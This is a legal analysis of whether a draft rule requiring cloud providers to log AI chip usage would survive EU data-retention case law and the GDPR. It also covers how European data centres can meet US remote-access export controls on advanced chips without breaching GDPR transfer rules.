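Part (b) of the draft rule requires the provider to log the account, IP address, time, number of chips and utilisation for every job, and part (c) requires it to keep the log for five years. Finding unreported training runs does not require that much data. But a government might want the log for other purposes, such as tracing whoever used rented chips in a cyberattack, and nobody can know in advance which entries that would require. States made the same argument for blanket retention of telephone records. Whether parts (b) and (c) are lawful therefore depends largely on whether the Court of Justice would treat a usage log like those records, which it has not decided.

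### Why the retention rulings might apply

The nearest precedent is the ruling on hosting providers in *La Quadrature du Net I*. By the Court's description, French hosts had to keep records with close counterparts to the account, IP address and time in part (b), but not to the number of chips or their utilisation.

It is unclear whether renting out chips counts as hosting, but governments are already considering data retention duties for cloud companies. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* (2025) reports that an internal Council document from November 2025 lists cloud storage among the services a future EU retention law could cover.

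A usage log can also reveal a lot about the people in it. An engineer who starts 30 jobs a day on 220 days a year generates 33,000 rows in five years. Each row shows when she was working, and the IP address often shows roughly where. If her jobs stop every Friday at sunset and resume on Saturday night, she may be an observant Jew. A gap of several months suggests illness or parental leave. If she and a colleague regularly connect from the same home address at weekends, they are probably a couple. The Court gave similar examples for telephone records, including religious beliefs, health, places of residence and social relationships.

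It also found that retention can deter people from expressing themselves freely, especially whistleblowers and people bound by professional secrecy. If a journalist rented a chip to transcribe a leaked recording, for example, the log would show that she ran a six-hour job on the night she received it, even though the log would not contain the recording.

Adding network traffic could make the log far more intrusive. Part (b) does not include it, but cloud providers already measure it, and it helps distinguish training from other work. Recording only the total volume of data entering and leaving a cluster would reveal little about anyone. But if a company runs a mental health chatbot on rented chips, a record of every connection would include the IP addresses of the chatbot's users, possibly millions of people who do not rent chips themselves.

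### Why they might not

Companies rent most of the chips, and the GDPR usually does not protect information about companies. Chip-hour records, such as 512 chips used for nine hours, also reveal nothing about a person's friends, health or beliefs.

The Court's strongest language concerns laws that cover the communications of practically the entire population. Few people rent AI chips, which is a reasonable argument that a usage log does less harm overall, but the log is no less indiscriminate for that. The Court also objected that the laws did not distinguish, in light of their aim, between the people they covered, and part (b) does not distinguish between chip renters either. In *SpaceNet*, Germany had exempted email and the telephone lines of some 1,300 social and religious bodies, but the Court considered these exemptions negligible (Robinson, 2023, *Targeted Retention of Communications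 Metadata*).

A later judgment could be more lenient towards compute records than the Court has been towards telecoms data. The e-Privacy Directive in principle forbids anyone but the user from storing communications data without consent, and the Court has often reasoned that exceptions to this ban must not become the rule. The GDPR contains no such ban, and a cloud provider may keep some logs for its own billing and security. The Court nevertheless applied its telecoms findings to hosts with the necessary adjustments, but it did not say what those adjustments were.

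The best precedent for a defender of logging is *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national authorities, which screen the data and store them for five years. The Court accepted that the authorities could store the data of every passenger covered by the directive for the first six months, because this helped them find previously unknown suspects. After that, they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk of terrorism or serious crime connected with air travel.

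So a state may sometimes keep records about all of an industry's customers for a short time. A legislator could argue that renting AI chips is like boarding an international flight, an activity that gives the state a particular reason to check people, but the comparison has limits. Three months after the passenger judgment, the Court rejected Germany's ten weeks of blanket telecoms retention in *SpaceNet*, so it evidently considers communications data more sensitive. The passenger directive also serves only to combat terrorism and serious crime. And the Court refused to let authorities keep data for five years, the period in part (c), on passengers they had no reason to suspect.

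### The facts that decide it

A court would probably give more weight to what the rows reveal about people than to the name of the service. The table applies the rulings by analogy.

| Record | What it reveals about a person | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chip-hours under a company's name | Usually nothing | Outside the GDPR |
| Monthly chip-hours of an individual | Roughly how much she used and spent | Personal data, but probably not a serious interference |
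| Log of each job under a company's name, without logins or IP addresses | Little, unless the company is tiny | Mostly outside the GDPR |
| Log of each job with logins and IP addresses | When and from where each engineer works | Probably a serious interference |
| The same log with every network connection | Also who uses the services running on the chips | Very close to telecoms traffic data |

Under part (b), the provider would record 6,600 rows a year for the engineer who starts 30 jobs a day. A rule based on monthly totals would produce 12 figures a year for her whole company and no entry about her. If the Court had to rule on part (b), it would more likely than not apply the retention rulings, even though the chip count in each row is harmless, because the rule links a person's account to times and IP addresses for every customer.

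The legislator could then try to bring the log within one of the forms of retention that the Court allows.

### A compute threshold as targeting

The objective and non-discriminatory criteria for targeted retention do not have to be people or places. A compute threshold could be one.

A threshold based on the number of chips a customer rents is unlikely to be found discriminatory. In *SpaceNet*, the Court held that using a region's average crime rate was unlikely to discriminate, because the rate has nothing to do with characteristics such as ethnic origin. The same is true of the number of chips rented. A rule that selected customers by nationality would be much harder to defend.

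The requirement of objectivity is harder to meet. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour compute thresholds partly because they are objective, meaning that anyone can measure them, but also call computation an indirect proxy for risk. The Court also requires evidence of at least an indirect link between the customers above the threshold and serious crime or a serious threat to security.

Training a large model is legal, and failing to notify the European Commission about it is not a serious crime. A legislator who wants detailed logs of large customers therefore has to show that computing on this scale creates a serious threat to public security. The legislator could draw on the Court's remarks about airports and stations, where it lets states retain data because the places are vulnerable, although nearly all the travellers are innocent. A cluster of 10,000 chips is arguably vulnerable in a similar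 way, since a thief or a hostile state could do unusual damage with it. No court has considered this argument. If the aim is only to find missing notifications, the legislator should stay with monthly totals, which are easier to justify.

Belgium's 2022 law limits the retention of traffic and location data to designated zones, but its crime thresholds are so low that the zones cover the whole country. The zones include railway stations, prisons, motorways and the Royal Palace. According to Robinson, a judicial province or police district also becomes a zone if police record at least three listed offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants, averaged over three years. At seven offences, data is stored for the maximum of 12 months. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, had a researcher map the zones using public crime statistics. The national average was 11 offences, and every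 judicial province exceeded seven except Eupen, which had 5.5 and still qualified for nine months. Breyer accused the government of choosing the thresholds to produce this result.

EDRi makes a similar complaint about Belgium and Denmark, and Robinson agrees in principle that a law covering nearly everyone can be called targeted only with "a heavy dose of sophistry". The Court has not ruled on the Belgian zones, and its press release on Advocate General Szpunar's Opinion in the pending Belgian case does not mention them.

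The same could happen with compute. Monitoring from a tenth of the AI Act's training threshold would reach at most about 1.3% of the invented provider's customers, but a threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models could reach all of them. Belgium's law requires the official evaluation to state what percentage of the territory the zones cover. This safeguard is worth copying, and a compute law could require providers to publish the percentage of customers whose jobs they log. It should avoid another Belgian provision, under which a telecoms company that cannot locate a device more precisely than "Belgium" may have to retain data for the entire country. The compute equivalent would require providers to log every customer if they cannot work out which accounts belong together.

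Targeted logging suits large training runs better than it suits telephone data. Germany told the European Commission that nobody can predict whose telephone data, from which region and period, the police will need. A huge training run is relevant because of its size, so someone searching for one knows what to look for. Germany's objection does apply if the aim is to trace people who misuse finished models on a few chips, and a size threshold would exclude most of them.

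### Separated storage

Another approach is to keep identities, IP addresses and other traffic data in watertight separation, as in *La Quadrature du Net II*, the Court's 2024 ruling. EDRi compares such a system to a black box. The police submit an IP address and a time, and the system returns only a name.

For a cloud provider, this would mean roughly the following:

1. Store customers' identities, network addresses and job details in separate systems, with a different code for the customer in each.
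2. Keep the key that links the codes in a closed component that can only answer the question of who was using a certain address at a certain time.
3. Block searches in the other direction, such as a request for every job by a named engineer.
4. Have an independent body test the system regularly.

If an engineer keeps the same code in the job records for a year, the pattern of her working hours remains visible and may be enough to identify her. The provider could change the codes every day, after adding the day's chip-hours to the customer's monthly total. It would also have to prevent its staff from using the billing system, which necessarily contains both names and hours, to match the codes to names. EDRi doubts that even internet companies, which have had since 2024 to prepare, now meet the Court's requirements.

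The Court's exception concerns the IP address that an internet company assigns to its customer. By itself, that record shows who had an address, but not what the person did with it. When a cloud provider logs the address from which a customer connects, the entry also shows which service she used and when, so it fits the exception poorly. The address that the cloud provider assigns to a rented machine fits better, and it is also the one that the victim of an attack would see. A legislator that wants to trace attacks should therefore require records of machine addresses, but not of the addresses from which customers connect.

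Separated storage serves the police better than an AI regulator. The police can identify the customer behind a known attack, but nobody can search the whole log for suspicious behaviour, because that would combine data the provider has to keep apart.

The 2024 judgment also covers only some of the data in a usage log. If the Court follows Szpunar and extends its reasoning to all traffic and location data, a state could probably make providers keep every customer's job times and chip counts in this way. Part (b) would still fail, because it puts every field in the same row.

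### Freezing records when a suspicion arises

A quick freeze is an order to preserve particular records that a provider already has, so it doesn't require logging everyone. Under national law, such orders last 30 days in Slovenia (extendable to 60), 90 days in Spain, Italy and Poland (extendable in Spain and Italy), and 12 months in Austria, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. Many of these powers follow the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which covers data stored on any computer system, not just telecoms data.

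Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed a judge or prosecutor in one member state to send a preservation order to a service provider in another. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30, and for longer if the authority confirms that it has requested the data. Authorities can issue the order for any criminal offence, whereas the Court has allowed states to freeze traffic data only to fight serious crime or protect national security, and the Court has not yet had to reconcile the two rules.

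The regulation covers some cloud companies but perhaps not all. It applies to telecoms, domain name services, online services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or otherwise process data for users, if storage is a defining component of the service. A large cloud company that keeps customers' training data and finished models next to the chips almost certainly qualifies. A marketplace that matches customers with other people's idle chips, and wipes the machines after each job, could argue that it does not. If that argument succeeded, the authorities would have to rely on national law and older forms of cooperation between states.

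Suppose a provider deletes login addresses after 30 days. If someone uses its machines for an attack on 1 March and the police send an order on 22 March, the addresses still exist. If the police don't trace the attack to the provider until June, only the billing records remain. The expert group set up by the Commission argued, about the e-Evidence Regulation in general, that orders work only if there are data left to preserve. EDRi replies that the data companies keep for commercial reasons are enough. For compute, EDRi's argument is fairly strong when investigators need to know who rented a machine, because billing records last for years, but weaker when they need to know which employee used it.

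An AI regulator cannot use the e-Evidence Regulation for ordinary supervision, because it applies to criminal proceedings. A compute law could give the regulator its own power to order the preservation of a large customer's records when the totals and the notifications do not match. Such orders would affect a few companies at a time and would be much easier to defend than logging every customer's workloads.

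### Flagging suspicious jobs automatically

Software would have to search the usage logs of 100,000 customers, because nobody could read them all. In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the Court examined a French law that required telecoms companies to check everyone's traffic data against criteria set by the authorities, looking for signs of terrorism. Although the companies did not reveal any names at that stage, the Court held that the data were still personal because the authorities could identify people later. It also held that the analysis was a particularly serious interference in itself. A state may therefore order such analysis only under the conditions that apply to blanket retention for national security.

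The criteria must also be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human must check each match before anyone acts on it. The authority must publish general information about the analysis. If it identifies someone for closer examination, it must notify that person once doing so can no longer harm its work.

*Ligue des droits humains* adds a limit that matters for AI companies in particular. The passenger directive requires authorities to use criteria set in advance. The Court held that this requirement rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It also warned that a passenger may be unable to challenge a result effectively if nobody can explain why the program picked her out.

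Researchers usually train a classifier to recognise AI workloads from telemetry. The judgment does not clearly prohibit a classifier that humans have tested and fixed before use, but an opaque one would raise the Court's second concern. A written rule, such as "more than 3,000 chips for 60 days at steady power, with no notification", is safer because a customer can understand it and show that it misdescribes her job. Nationality or a foreign IP address is a risky criterion because it may discriminate indirectly by ethnic origin.

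False alarms also make mass screening hard to justify. Suppose 10 of 100,000 customers are misusing their chips, and the software catches 95% of misusers while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 5,000 innocent customers and nine or ten misusers, so only about one flagged customer in 530 is a misuser. If the software screens only the 1,260 or so customers large enough to matter, and all 10 misusers are among them, the share rises to about one in eight. In the passenger case, human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly, and the Court called the number of errors fairly substantial.

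These limits would not prevent a provider from adding up chip-hours and sending an alert when a company nears a threshold. The total requires hardly any personal data and isn't used to judge anyone's behaviour. A duty to scan every customer's jobs for suspicious patterns is much closer to the French law. If the scan covered a log with accounts and IP addresses, the duty would probably be lawful only on grounds of national security.

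### The national security route

The EU cannot use national security to justify its own logging duty, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. An EU regulation on compute would have to rely on other aims, such as public security. A single member state could require logging on its own territory, but customers could then rent chips in a neighbouring state.

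A state that requires companies to log workloads remains bound by EU law. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, when a state makes a company keep data, the company's activity falls under EU law whatever the purpose. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights mainly govern cases where an intelligence service collects data itself, without placing duties on companies. The Court based this reasoning on the e-Privacy Directive for telecoms companies, and added that the GDPR works in the same way when private parties process data for public security or law enforcement.

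Robinson cites Cameron, a legal scholar who questions this reasoning. The e-Privacy Directive both excludes the state's security activities from its scope and allows exceptions for national security, and Cameron thinks the governments may have included both to make doubly sure that the Court stayed out of security matters. In 2021 the member states tried to overturn the Court's interpretation through a new e-Privacy Regulation, but the Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. A compute log would fall mainly under the GDPR, so the states would have to amend that as well.

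#### Whether AI misuse is a sufficient threat

The state would have to show a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". Al Ramiah and colleagues describe dangers, including help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, that are grave enough. They cite an estimate that leading AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

An estimate of this kind would probably not meet the requirement of concrete circumstances in *G.D.*, because a forecast about the whole industry does not identify who might attack, with what or when. A government would have a better case if tests showed that available models could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and its intelligence service knew of a group trying to rent chips for that purpose. Test results without a known group are harder to classify. They are concrete evidence of what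 an attacker could do, and "foreseeable" must cover some threats that do not yet exist, but the Court has not said how much evidence of intent it needs.

Accidents fit less well within the Court's definition of national security, which refers to preventing and punishing activities such as terrorism. A well-meaning developer who loses control of a model might cause as much damage as a terrorist, but her work is lawful until something goes wrong.

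A retention order justified by AI risk in general would also have no obvious end, because most people who worry about advanced AI expect the danger to grow for years. The Court lets a state renew an order while the threat lasts, but says that retention "cannot be systematic in nature".

#### The French example

France has relied on a continuous threat to justify blanket retention of telecoms data, and its courts have accepted this. After *La Quadrature du Net I*, the French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to rule that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. Robinson reports that the Conseil d'État declined in April 2021, but interpreted national security very broadly, to include industrial and scientific espionage, sabotage and the rise of extremist groups as well as terrorism. French law now lets the prime minister order retention by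 decree for a year at a time, and such orders can cover hosting companies.

A government that wanted to log AI workloads could not rely on the French practice alone, because it shows only what national courts will tolerate. The theft of an AI company's model by a foreign state would easily fit the French definition, and a French order might already reach cloud companies that store customers' data. But a provider or customer who challenged a compute order could ask the national court to refer the case to the Court of Justice, where an order renewed every year without a change in the evidence would be vulnerable.

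Success would also give the government only limited use of the logs. The authorities could not use a log kept for national security to check notifications under the AI Act or, under *G.D.*, to investigate even a murder. Robinson notes that France's highest criminal court has nevertheless accepted the use of such data against serious crime, but regulators in other countries should not rely on that position for enforcement.

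### Parts (b) and (c)

Part (b) would probably be unlawful. It covers every customer, links accounts to times and IP addresses, and serves no stated aim, so it fits none of the forms of retention the Court allows. The main uncertainty is whether the Court would see a usage log as less sensitive than a host's records. Even if it did, the log would have to pass the ordinary necessity test, which part (b) fails for every purpose considered so far.

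Part (c) is even weaker. After *SpaceNet* and the passenger judgment, keeping login times and home IP addresses for five years would be very hard to defend for customers under no suspicion. A shorter period alone would not make the log defensible.

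## US rules that require European data centres to identify customers

European data centres may have to investigate who owns their customers even if the EU never adopts a compute monitoring rule. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and those restrictions still apply after a chip leaves the country. In November 2026 the US extended them to data centres that rent such chips to Chinese companies over the internet. A European operator that uses American chips must now comply with both US law, which gives it a reason to collect information about its customers, and the GDPR, which limits what it may collect and send abroad.

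### What the US rule controls

The new restriction comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule adds § 744.24 to Title 15 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers an earlier US rule, listed China, Russia,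 Belarus, Iran and Venezuela among the group's members.

Earlier US rules did not stop such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, US rules had already covered sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries since November 2023, according to the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

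"A large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

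At 40% utilisation, 760 chips would take a little over a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Newer chips reach the US limit in smaller numbers. About 330 B200s are enough, because each has a TPP of about 36,000.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. It is less clear whether several Chinese customers count together, because the rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If customers are counted together, ten Chinese-owned start-ups with 80 chips each would exceed the limit, so a cautious operator would also want to know who owns its smaller customers.

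If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the rule requires its owner or operator to obtain a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

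### What the operator has to find out

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" and check whether persons in the listed countries own or control a customer, even through other companies. The rule does not specify which documents an operator should collect. The 2024 US proposal was far more specific, listing payment details and IP addresses. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, is also more explicit about the method, since it requires recipients to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" against unauthorised remote access.

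The new rule also amends Part 762 of the export regulations, which covers record-keeping. Part 762 has long required companies under US jurisdiction to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and produce them when US authorities ask. These are mainly business records such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, so the requirement is quite different from European-style laws that require companies to retain usage logs. It is debatable how far Part 762 binds a European company with no American business, but such a company still has a practical reason to comply because it needs more chips.

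Operators may collect much more customer information than they need. Even before the rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) advised data centres to know who owns and accesses the chips they host, and for what purposes. The law firm warned that operators outside the United States could be liable even for problems with a tenant's own tenant. Operators also cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant, because "knowledge" under US export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable. The authorities can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out.

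To apply § 744.24, an operator needs four facts: where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, how many chips the customer rents, whether the customer passes any of that capacity on, and whether the exemption for recommender systems applies. Establishing these facts does not require an engineer's login or home IP address.

Nationality usually does not determine whether the rule applies, because the rule refers to companies with headquarters in a listed country and to persons "in" one. A Chinese citizen who lives in Helsinki and owns a Finnish company is not in China. An operator that collected every owner's nationality would therefore gather data it usually does not need, and it could face a discrimination claim if it refused customers on the basis of nationality.

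### A lawful basis under the GDPR

Most of the four facts concern companies, so they usually fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR does apply when the operator records a contact person or when the chain of ownership ends with an individual.

The operator cannot rely on legal obligation or public task as the legal basis for processing that information, because under Article 6(3) GDPR neither can rest on US law alone, even if the penalty for breaking that law is severe. Consent and contract are also poorly suited, since an owner could withdraw consent and is not normally a party to the contract.

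Legitimate interests are the realistic legal basis for these checks. The operator wants to keep buying chips and avoid US penalties, and under *KNLTB* a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. In *Meta*, the Court held that a private company has, in principle, no legitimate interest of its own in sharing data to help law enforcement. A data centre that checks a customer's parent company can argue that it is protecting its own supply of equipment, which is closely connected to its business. This argument is fairly strong for a short ownership check, but weak for a permanent file of passports and logins kept in case US authorities ask for it.

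Under the necessity test, the operator should start with the company register and the corporate chain. It should ask about an individual only if information about the companies does not settle the matter, and it can record the answer without keeping a copy of the person's passport. A certificate that names only companies can stay on file for five years. Keeping personal documents requires a separate reason, such as a dispute with the US authorities, because the American storage period does not override the GDPR's storage limitation.

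### When US authorities ask for the records

Under Article 48 GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority that requires a company to hand over personal data is recognised or enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The rule is "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer" in the same chapter, so the company may still be able to send the data without such an agreement if one of those grounds applies.

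Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 48, adopted in final form in June 2025, the company needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and a separate ground for the transfer under Chapter V. An international agreement can supply both. If there is no suitable agreement, the Board accepts that the company may consider other grounds, but only in exceptional circumstances and case by case.

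The EU and the United States have an agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters. If the US Justice Department is investigating someone for smuggling chips, it can ask the Finnish authorities for help. They can order a data centre operator to produce the records, which gives the operator a legal obligation under Finnish law. The agreement does not cover routine requests that the Bureau of Industry and Security sends directly to an operator for a list of its customers' owners.

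Article 48 does not apply to a request from the chip supplier, because a supplier is neither a court nor an authority, but both of the Board's tests still apply. Under the final guidelines, if an American parent company receives an order from its own government and asks its European subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary must pass the same two tests before it sends personal data to the parent.

### Sending personal data to the United States

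Chapter V of the GDPR is meant to stop people from losing their protection when their data leave the EU. A company can send data abroad if the European Commission has decided that the destination offers adequate protection. If it has not, the company can provide safeguards, most often standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. If neither option is available, the company can use one of the narrow exceptions in Article 49.

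The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in July 2023, based on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The decision covers only American companies that have joined the framework and promised to follow its principles. An operator that has a lawful basis for sharing an owner's name may therefore send it to a chip supplier that has joined. The Bureau of Industry and Security cannot join because it is a government agency, so the framework does not cover data that the operator sends to it directly.

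The distinction offers less protection than it seems to, because the framework lets participating companies disclose data to meet US legal and national security requirements. Once the supplier has the owner's name on file in California, the US government may be able to obtain it there. An operator that sends the name knowing that the supplier will forward it should weigh this in the balancing test. The Court of Justice has not decided whether such an arrangement circumvents Article 48.

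The Court struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, largely because US intelligence agencies had broad access to Europeans' data and people had no effective remedy. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the third framework, arguing that the Data Protection Review Court, the new US body that hears complaints, was not independent and that US agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval.

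The EU's General Court dismissed Philippe Latombe's challenge to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in *Latombe v Commission* on 3 September 2025. It found that the US review court was sufficiently independent, partly because the US government has limited power to dismiss its judges. It also held that bulk collection did not need prior approval if a court could review it afterwards. But the General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider later events, such as the removal in January 2025 of three members of the board that oversees privacy in US intelligence work.

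Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework remains valid unless that court annuls it, but an operator would be unwise to rely on it alone. The usual fallback with a supplier is standard contract clauses. These require the parties to assess US surveillance law themselves, so a judgment against the framework could weaken the clauses too.

### Why American national security does not fit Article 49

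Article 49 allows a transfer that is necessary for "important reasons of public interest", but under Article 49(4) either EU law or the national law that binds the controller must recognise that interest. A US interest in keeping advanced chips away from a foreign army is therefore not enough on its own. Without this limit, any foreign government could qualify for the exception by passing a statute, and Article 48 would have very little effect.

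The Board's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 require more than a foreign investigation whose aim also exists, in the abstract, in European law. The operator therefore could not rely only on the EU's own export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. An international agreement committing both sides to cooperate on the aim of the investigation would be much better evidence that the EU recognises the interest. The EU could also adopt a law recognising an interest in checking remote access to chips, but § 744.24 has no European counterpart so far.

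Two other exceptions are more useful. The first covers transfers necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, including in proceedings before a regulator. If the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses an operator of breaking the rule, the operator can send the data it needs for its defence. It could perhaps also use the exception when applying for a licence, since the Board's guidelines allow its use in the comparable case of a company seeking approval for a merger abroad. The exception covers only occasional transfers, so it would not cover a monthly report.

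The other is for compelling legitimate interests. The transfer must not be repetitive, may concern only a limited number of people, and must have suitable safeguards. The operator must also inform the data protection authority and the people concerned. Transferring a single owner's name might qualify if no other route is available.

### The dispute over laws that reach abroad

American supporters of § 744.24 argue that a ban on selling chips achieves little if the buyer can rent them elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "closing dangerous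 export control loopholes". On this view, American technology comes with conditions, and a foreign company that dislikes them can buy other technology. The rule also puts pressure on governments, because countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip supplies.

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American investigators with a warrant or other valid legal order demand data from a provider under US jurisdiction, even if the data are on a server in Europe. The statute it amended covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, so it fits chip rental better than the EU's e-Evidence Regulation does. If a European law made Amazon or Microsoft keep usage logs in Frankfurt, US investigators might be able to demand them from the parent company.

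In a 2019 paper, the US Justice Department argued that the act confirmed a long-standing principle and matched the Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each member to be able to compel companies on its territory to produce data under their control. In November 2026, the US government instructed its diplomats to put the American case to other governments. The US argument about consistency has some merit, because the e-Evidence Regulation also applies wherever a provider stores the data, and the GDPR binds many companies outside Europe.

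European institutions object mainly to orders that bypass them. Recital 115 of the GDPR warns that foreign laws with extraterritorial effect may breach international law and undermine the protection of people in the EU. In 2019, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded that, without an international agreement, companies would rarely have a lawful basis for obeying a CLOUD Act order. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft France executive whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's permission. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

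Section 744.24 conflicts with the GDPR much less than the CLOUD Act does. A CLOUD Act order can demand the contents of someone's account, which are highly revealing personal data, while an operator can comply with § 744.24 almost entirely with information about companies. European governments may still object to the US deciding who can rent computers in Europe, but on grounds of trade and sovereignty rather than data protection. The GDPR doesn't prohibit an operator from refusing a Chinese-owned company or telling a supplier that it has done so. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, covers listed US measures on Cuba and Iran but not the chip rules.

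### An operator in Finland

Suppose an operator in Finland rents 1,000 H100 chips to Havu Models Oy, an invented company. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, well above the threshold, so the operator would need a licence if Havu had a Chinese parent. The operator's American chip supplier asks for proof that Havu has no such parent.

The Finnish operator checks the company register and Havu's shareholder list. A holding company in Tampere owns 60% of Havu, and a Dutch investment company owns the rest. Havu's founder is the sole owner of the holding company. The operator can answer the supplier as follows.

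| The supplier's question | What the operator can send | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who rents the chips? | Havu's name, registration number and office address | The name and email address of Havu's contact person |
| Who is the parent? | The names, head offices and stakes of the two companies | The founder's name, nationality and passport |
| How much computing power does it rent? | 1,000 H100 chips, 15.8 million TPP, start and end dates | Logins, IP addresses and times of individual jobs |
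| Can a Chinese company use the chips indirectly? | Havu's written promise not to sublet them, or the total it sublets to companies from listed countries | Names of the subtenants' staff |
| Who vouches for the answers? | The operator's electronic seal, which EU law provides for companies | An employee's signature |

The seal matters because, under *L.H.*, the name and signature of someone who signs for a company are personal data. If the supplier wants independent confirmation, an auditor in Finland can inspect the shareholder list and give the supplier only the conclusion.

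The supplier might point out that the US rule also refers to control by "persons", and ask whether any individual owner is in China. The operator can check where the founder lives and reply that it found no such person. Havu's holding company has only one owner, whom the supplier could look up, so the reply arguably reveals something about her. The operator should therefore treat the reply as personal data, but legitimate interests would very probably cover it because it reveals so little. For the transfer, the operator can use the Data Privacy Framework if the supplier has joined it, or standard contractual clauses otherwise.

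Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security then writes to the operator and demands the founder's passport and a year of login records for Havu's 50 engineers. Because of Article 48, the letter alone does not oblige the operator to comply under European law. The operator can send the bureau the same facts about Havu that it sent the supplier. If the bureau suspects a crime, the US authorities can request the information through the Finnish authorities. If the bureau brings a case against the operator for renting to a Chinese company, the operator may send the evidence of ownership it needs to defend itself, which might include the founder's name. The engineers' login records would show when and where they worked but would do little to prove who owns Havu.

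## Worked example: testing and redrafting a compute monitoring rule

All four parts of the draft rule would probably fail in court, but a legislator who mainly wants to find unreported training runs can rewrite it and keep most of its usefulness for that aim. The legislator also has to complete some formal steps, which produce much of the evidence a court will later ask for.

### Impact assessment and consultation

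A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis that a controller must complete before it starts any processing likely to put people at high risk. Article 35 GDPR lists three cases that always require one, including large-scale processing of health data, but the list is not exhaustive. A usage log fits none of the three neatly, but one that shows when and where thousands of engineers work would very probably count as high risk.

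| Step | Who must act | When | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 35 GDPR) | The provider and the regulator, each for its own records | Before processing starts | A description of the processing and its purposes; its necessity and proportionality; the risks to people; the measures against those risks |
| Impact assessment during legislation (Article 35(10)) | Whoever prepares the law | Before adoption | The same points, within the law's general impact assessment |
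| Consultation on a national draft (Article 36(4)) | The member state | While it prepares the proposal | The data protection authority comments on the draft; the GDPR sets no format or deadline |
| Consultation on an EU proposal (Regulation 2018/1725, Article 42) | The European Commission | After it adopts the proposal, or while it prepares a delegated or implementing act | The EDPS gives written advice within eight weeks |
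| Consultation by a controller (Article 36(1)) | The provider or regulator | Before processing starts, if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce | The authority gives written advice within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases |

The last step can delay a launch. A provider that wants to start on 1 September 2027 should consult the authority by 26 May, and preferably earlier, because the authority can pause the review period while it waits for information.

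The EDPB published a template for impact assessments in April 2026 (*Enhancing compliance and consistency*, 2026). Controllers may use another format if it covers the required points (Hayes Solicitors, *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*). The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have the EDPB list which kinds of processing need an assessment and which do not (Addleshaw Goddard).

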